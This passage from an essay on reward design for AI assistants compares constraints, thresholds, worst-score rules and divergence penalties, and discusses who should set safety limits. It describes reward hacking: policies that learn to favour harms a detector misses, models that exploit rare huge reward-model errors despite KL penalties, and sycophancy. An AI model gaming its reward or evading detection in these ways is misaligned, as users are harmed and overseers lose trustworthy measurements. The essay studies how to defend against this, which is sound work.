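The penalty in this run had no limit, but a constraint on detected harm could have the same effect, because a Lagrange multiplier also acts as a penalty. Occasional audits are one protection. If people read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions with policy B, they should find about 40 incidents, compared with the detector's 10, and the operator would know that the detector was missing three-quarters of them. The audit's results have to stay out of the training reward, or training will start to favour incidents that the auditors miss as well. Audits are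 expensive and don't help much with harm that even a careful reader can't see in a transcript.

### Strict priority, thresholds and the worst score

Strict priority, or lexicographic order, ranks options the way a dictionary ranks words. The most important objective decides, and the next one matters only if there is a tie. This suits people who believe that no amount of convenience can make up for harm, but it behaves strangely when objectives conflict slightly. Take policy A and two more invented policies:

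| Policy | Incidents per million sessions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 80% |
| D | 900 | 40% |
| E | 1,100 | 90% |

If safety takes strict priority, D ranks first. Compared with A, it prevents 100 incidents per million sessions but halves the share of problems solved. The second objective matters only when safety rates tie exactly, which almost never happens with measured rates, so in practice it has no influence. Chance differences in a test would also decide many close cases.

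A threshold makes strict priority more usable. The designers could treat every incident rate up to 0.001 as equally good and then choose the policy that solves the most problems. They would choose A, because D solves fewer problems and E exceeds the threshold. As long as some policy meets the threshold, this rule gives the same answer as a constraint. When none does, a constrained problem has no solution and its multiplier keeps growing, while the threshold rule can still choose the policy with the lowest incident rate.

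The threshold still lets a small difference in incident rate decide the choice. E causes only one more incident per 10,000 sessions than A and solves ten more problems per hundred, yet it loses. Whether that is right depends on how bad an incident is. Most people would probably choose E if an incident means that the assistant was rude, but A if it means a dangerous overdose. A weighted sum handles such slight conflicts better. Scoring each policy by its share of problems solved minus 50 times its incident rate gives 0.845 for E, 0.75 for A and 0.355 for D.

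Judging each policy by its worst score, the rule that favoured the balanced assistant over the two extremes, works only if the scores are comparable. In the original five-term example, let 1 be the best score on every measure:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Session length | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Low cost | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| SLO attainment | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Few failures | 0.95 | 0.97 |
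| Few incidents | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| **Worst score** | **0.40** | **0.60** |

B wins again. Safety is each policy's best score, so it has no effect under a rule that uses only the worst one. The designers could rescale it so that a rate of 0.005 scores 0. A's safety score would then be 0.80 and B's 0.20, and A would win by 0.40 to 0.20. If they set the zero at 0.01 instead, B's safety score would be 0.60 and B would win. Under this rule, the choice of scale matters as much as a weight does in a sum.

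### Staying close to a trusted policy

All the rules so far assume that the operator measures the right things. Restrained optimisation is supposed to help even when the operator doesn't. The designers pick a policy whose behaviour they already accept and penalise the new policy for moving away from it, so the optimiser has less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why this can work. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have in mind. Among human drivers, for instance, a higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than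 the base policy had. Under these definitions, a mediocre result that still improves on the base policy is not reward hacking, and a proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about situations that the base policy never reaches.

They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = sum of (new frequency − old frequency)² / old frequency

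The sum runs over every combination of situation and action. Because it divides by the old frequency, the same increase produces a larger χ² when the behaviour was rare. If a policy raises a behaviour from 50% of cases to 59%, χ² is about 0.03. If it raises one from 1% to 10%, also nine points, χ² is about 0.82.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter version of the bound. If g is the gain in the proxy and both rewards are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

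true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

For a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is:

| Correlation r | χ² = 2 | χ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.46 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | −0.37 | −2.10 |

A negative figure means that a loss is possible but not certain. With a correlation of 0.9, improvement is guaranteed only up to a χ² of about 5.3, and with 0.5, only up to about 1.3. The designers must know the correlation to use the formula, but they can estimate it from the base policy alone, for instance by having people rate a few thousand ordinary sessions and comparing the ratings with the proxy.

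#### Why the usual penalty can fail

Developers of language models already use a penalty of this kind, normally the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the old one to produce each output. Because a logarithm grows slowly, this penalty can be too weak when the reward model makes rare but enormous errors.

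Suppose such errors follow a power law, in which the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. The new model writes one absurdly overrated answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the old model:

| Score of the overrated answer | Chance under the old model | Rise in average reward | KL divergence | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 10 | 0.15 | 316 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 10,000 | 0.36 | 10,000,000 |

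The second answer raises the reward a thousand times as much as the first, while the KL divergence only a little more than doubles. A big enough error in the reward will outweigh a KL penalty of any fixed weight, without benefiting users. Thomas Kwa and colleagues have proved a general version of this result. If the errors have a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the KL penalty is much safer. In this example, a penalty based on the square root of χ² would outweigh the reward because it grows faster.

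Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for comparing the situations that two policies reach, not just their actions. A coding agent that deletes one important file may differ from a trusted agent in a single action out of thousands, but all the situations that follow are different. They tested their penalty in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and in RLHF. It gave more true reward than the standard penalty in all four. In some cases, they struggled to find a strength of the standard penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement.

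#### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng go further and train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their method achieved better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty in five environments. Some of the rewards it considers represent goals that nobody would hold, so the method may sacrifice real gains to guard against them.

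They therefore also offer a version in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features. Designers can then read the worst-case weights and see which feature would be most harmful to undervalue. For the invented assistant, this version could show that incidents deserve more weight, but it could show the same for unsolved problems only if someone had included them as a feature.

#### What restraint gives up

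A harsh penalty on rare behaviour also discourages rare behaviour that is excellent. A model that almost never finds a correct proof would be penalised heavily for learning to find one, just as it would for learning to exploit the reward. A harsh penalty therefore suits a mature assistant better than a system that still has to learn its main skill.

The base policy must also be trustworthy. GG, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored, was milder but still sycophantic. A penalty for moving away from it would have limited further flattery, but it would also have hindered attempts to remove the existing flattery.

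### Who chooses the limits

In their survey of earlier work, Laidlaw and colleagues note that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing constraints and weights. They are right, but a limit is easier to discuss than a weight. A doctor, a regulator or a user can have an opinion on whether one incident per thousand sessions is acceptable, but very few people could say whether a weight should be 30 or 50.

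The multiplier also shows how much reward is lost by tightening the limit. For the invented assistant, a multiplier of about 50 means that tightening the limit from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers the reward by 0.05 points, as much as a ten-minute drop in average session length would. The people who have to agree on the limit can decide whether that loss is too large.

At present, developers mostly choose the limits themselves. In Safe RLHF, the researchers set the 14 categories of harm and the margin on the average cost, and crowdworkers judged individual answers against those categories. Kuaishou's engineers decided how closely the main policy had to follow the interaction policy. A team whose bonus depends on longer sessions has a reason to prefer a loose limit on incidents, so somebody outside that team should set it. There is a good case for a regulator to set the limits on serious harms, such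 as dangerous medical advice, because regulators already decide comparable questions about medicines and cars. For milder harms, such as excessive flattery, an operator would probably learn more from asking a range of users.

Limits also go out of date as a product and its users change. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a public document, the Reward Report, that designers keep revising after releasing a system. It records what the system optimises, why the designers chose that objective, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards, each describing a model at one point in time, would miss the designers' reasoning and how a system and its users change each other. They wrote sample reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a film recommender, a game-playing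 system and a traffic controller.

A report on the invented assistant might give the limit of 0.001 incidents, the people who agreed to it, the share of incidents the detector caught at the last audit, and a promise to reconsider if that share fell below 80%. Without the last two entries, readers couldn't tell a safer assistant from one whose incidents had become harder to detect.

A report on Facebook's 2018 feed would have let publishers, political parties and users see and challenge the assumption that comments are a sign of meaningful interaction, years before the documents leaked. But it would not have given them the power to change the weights, and Facebook kept the main formula even after its own researchers had found evidence against it.
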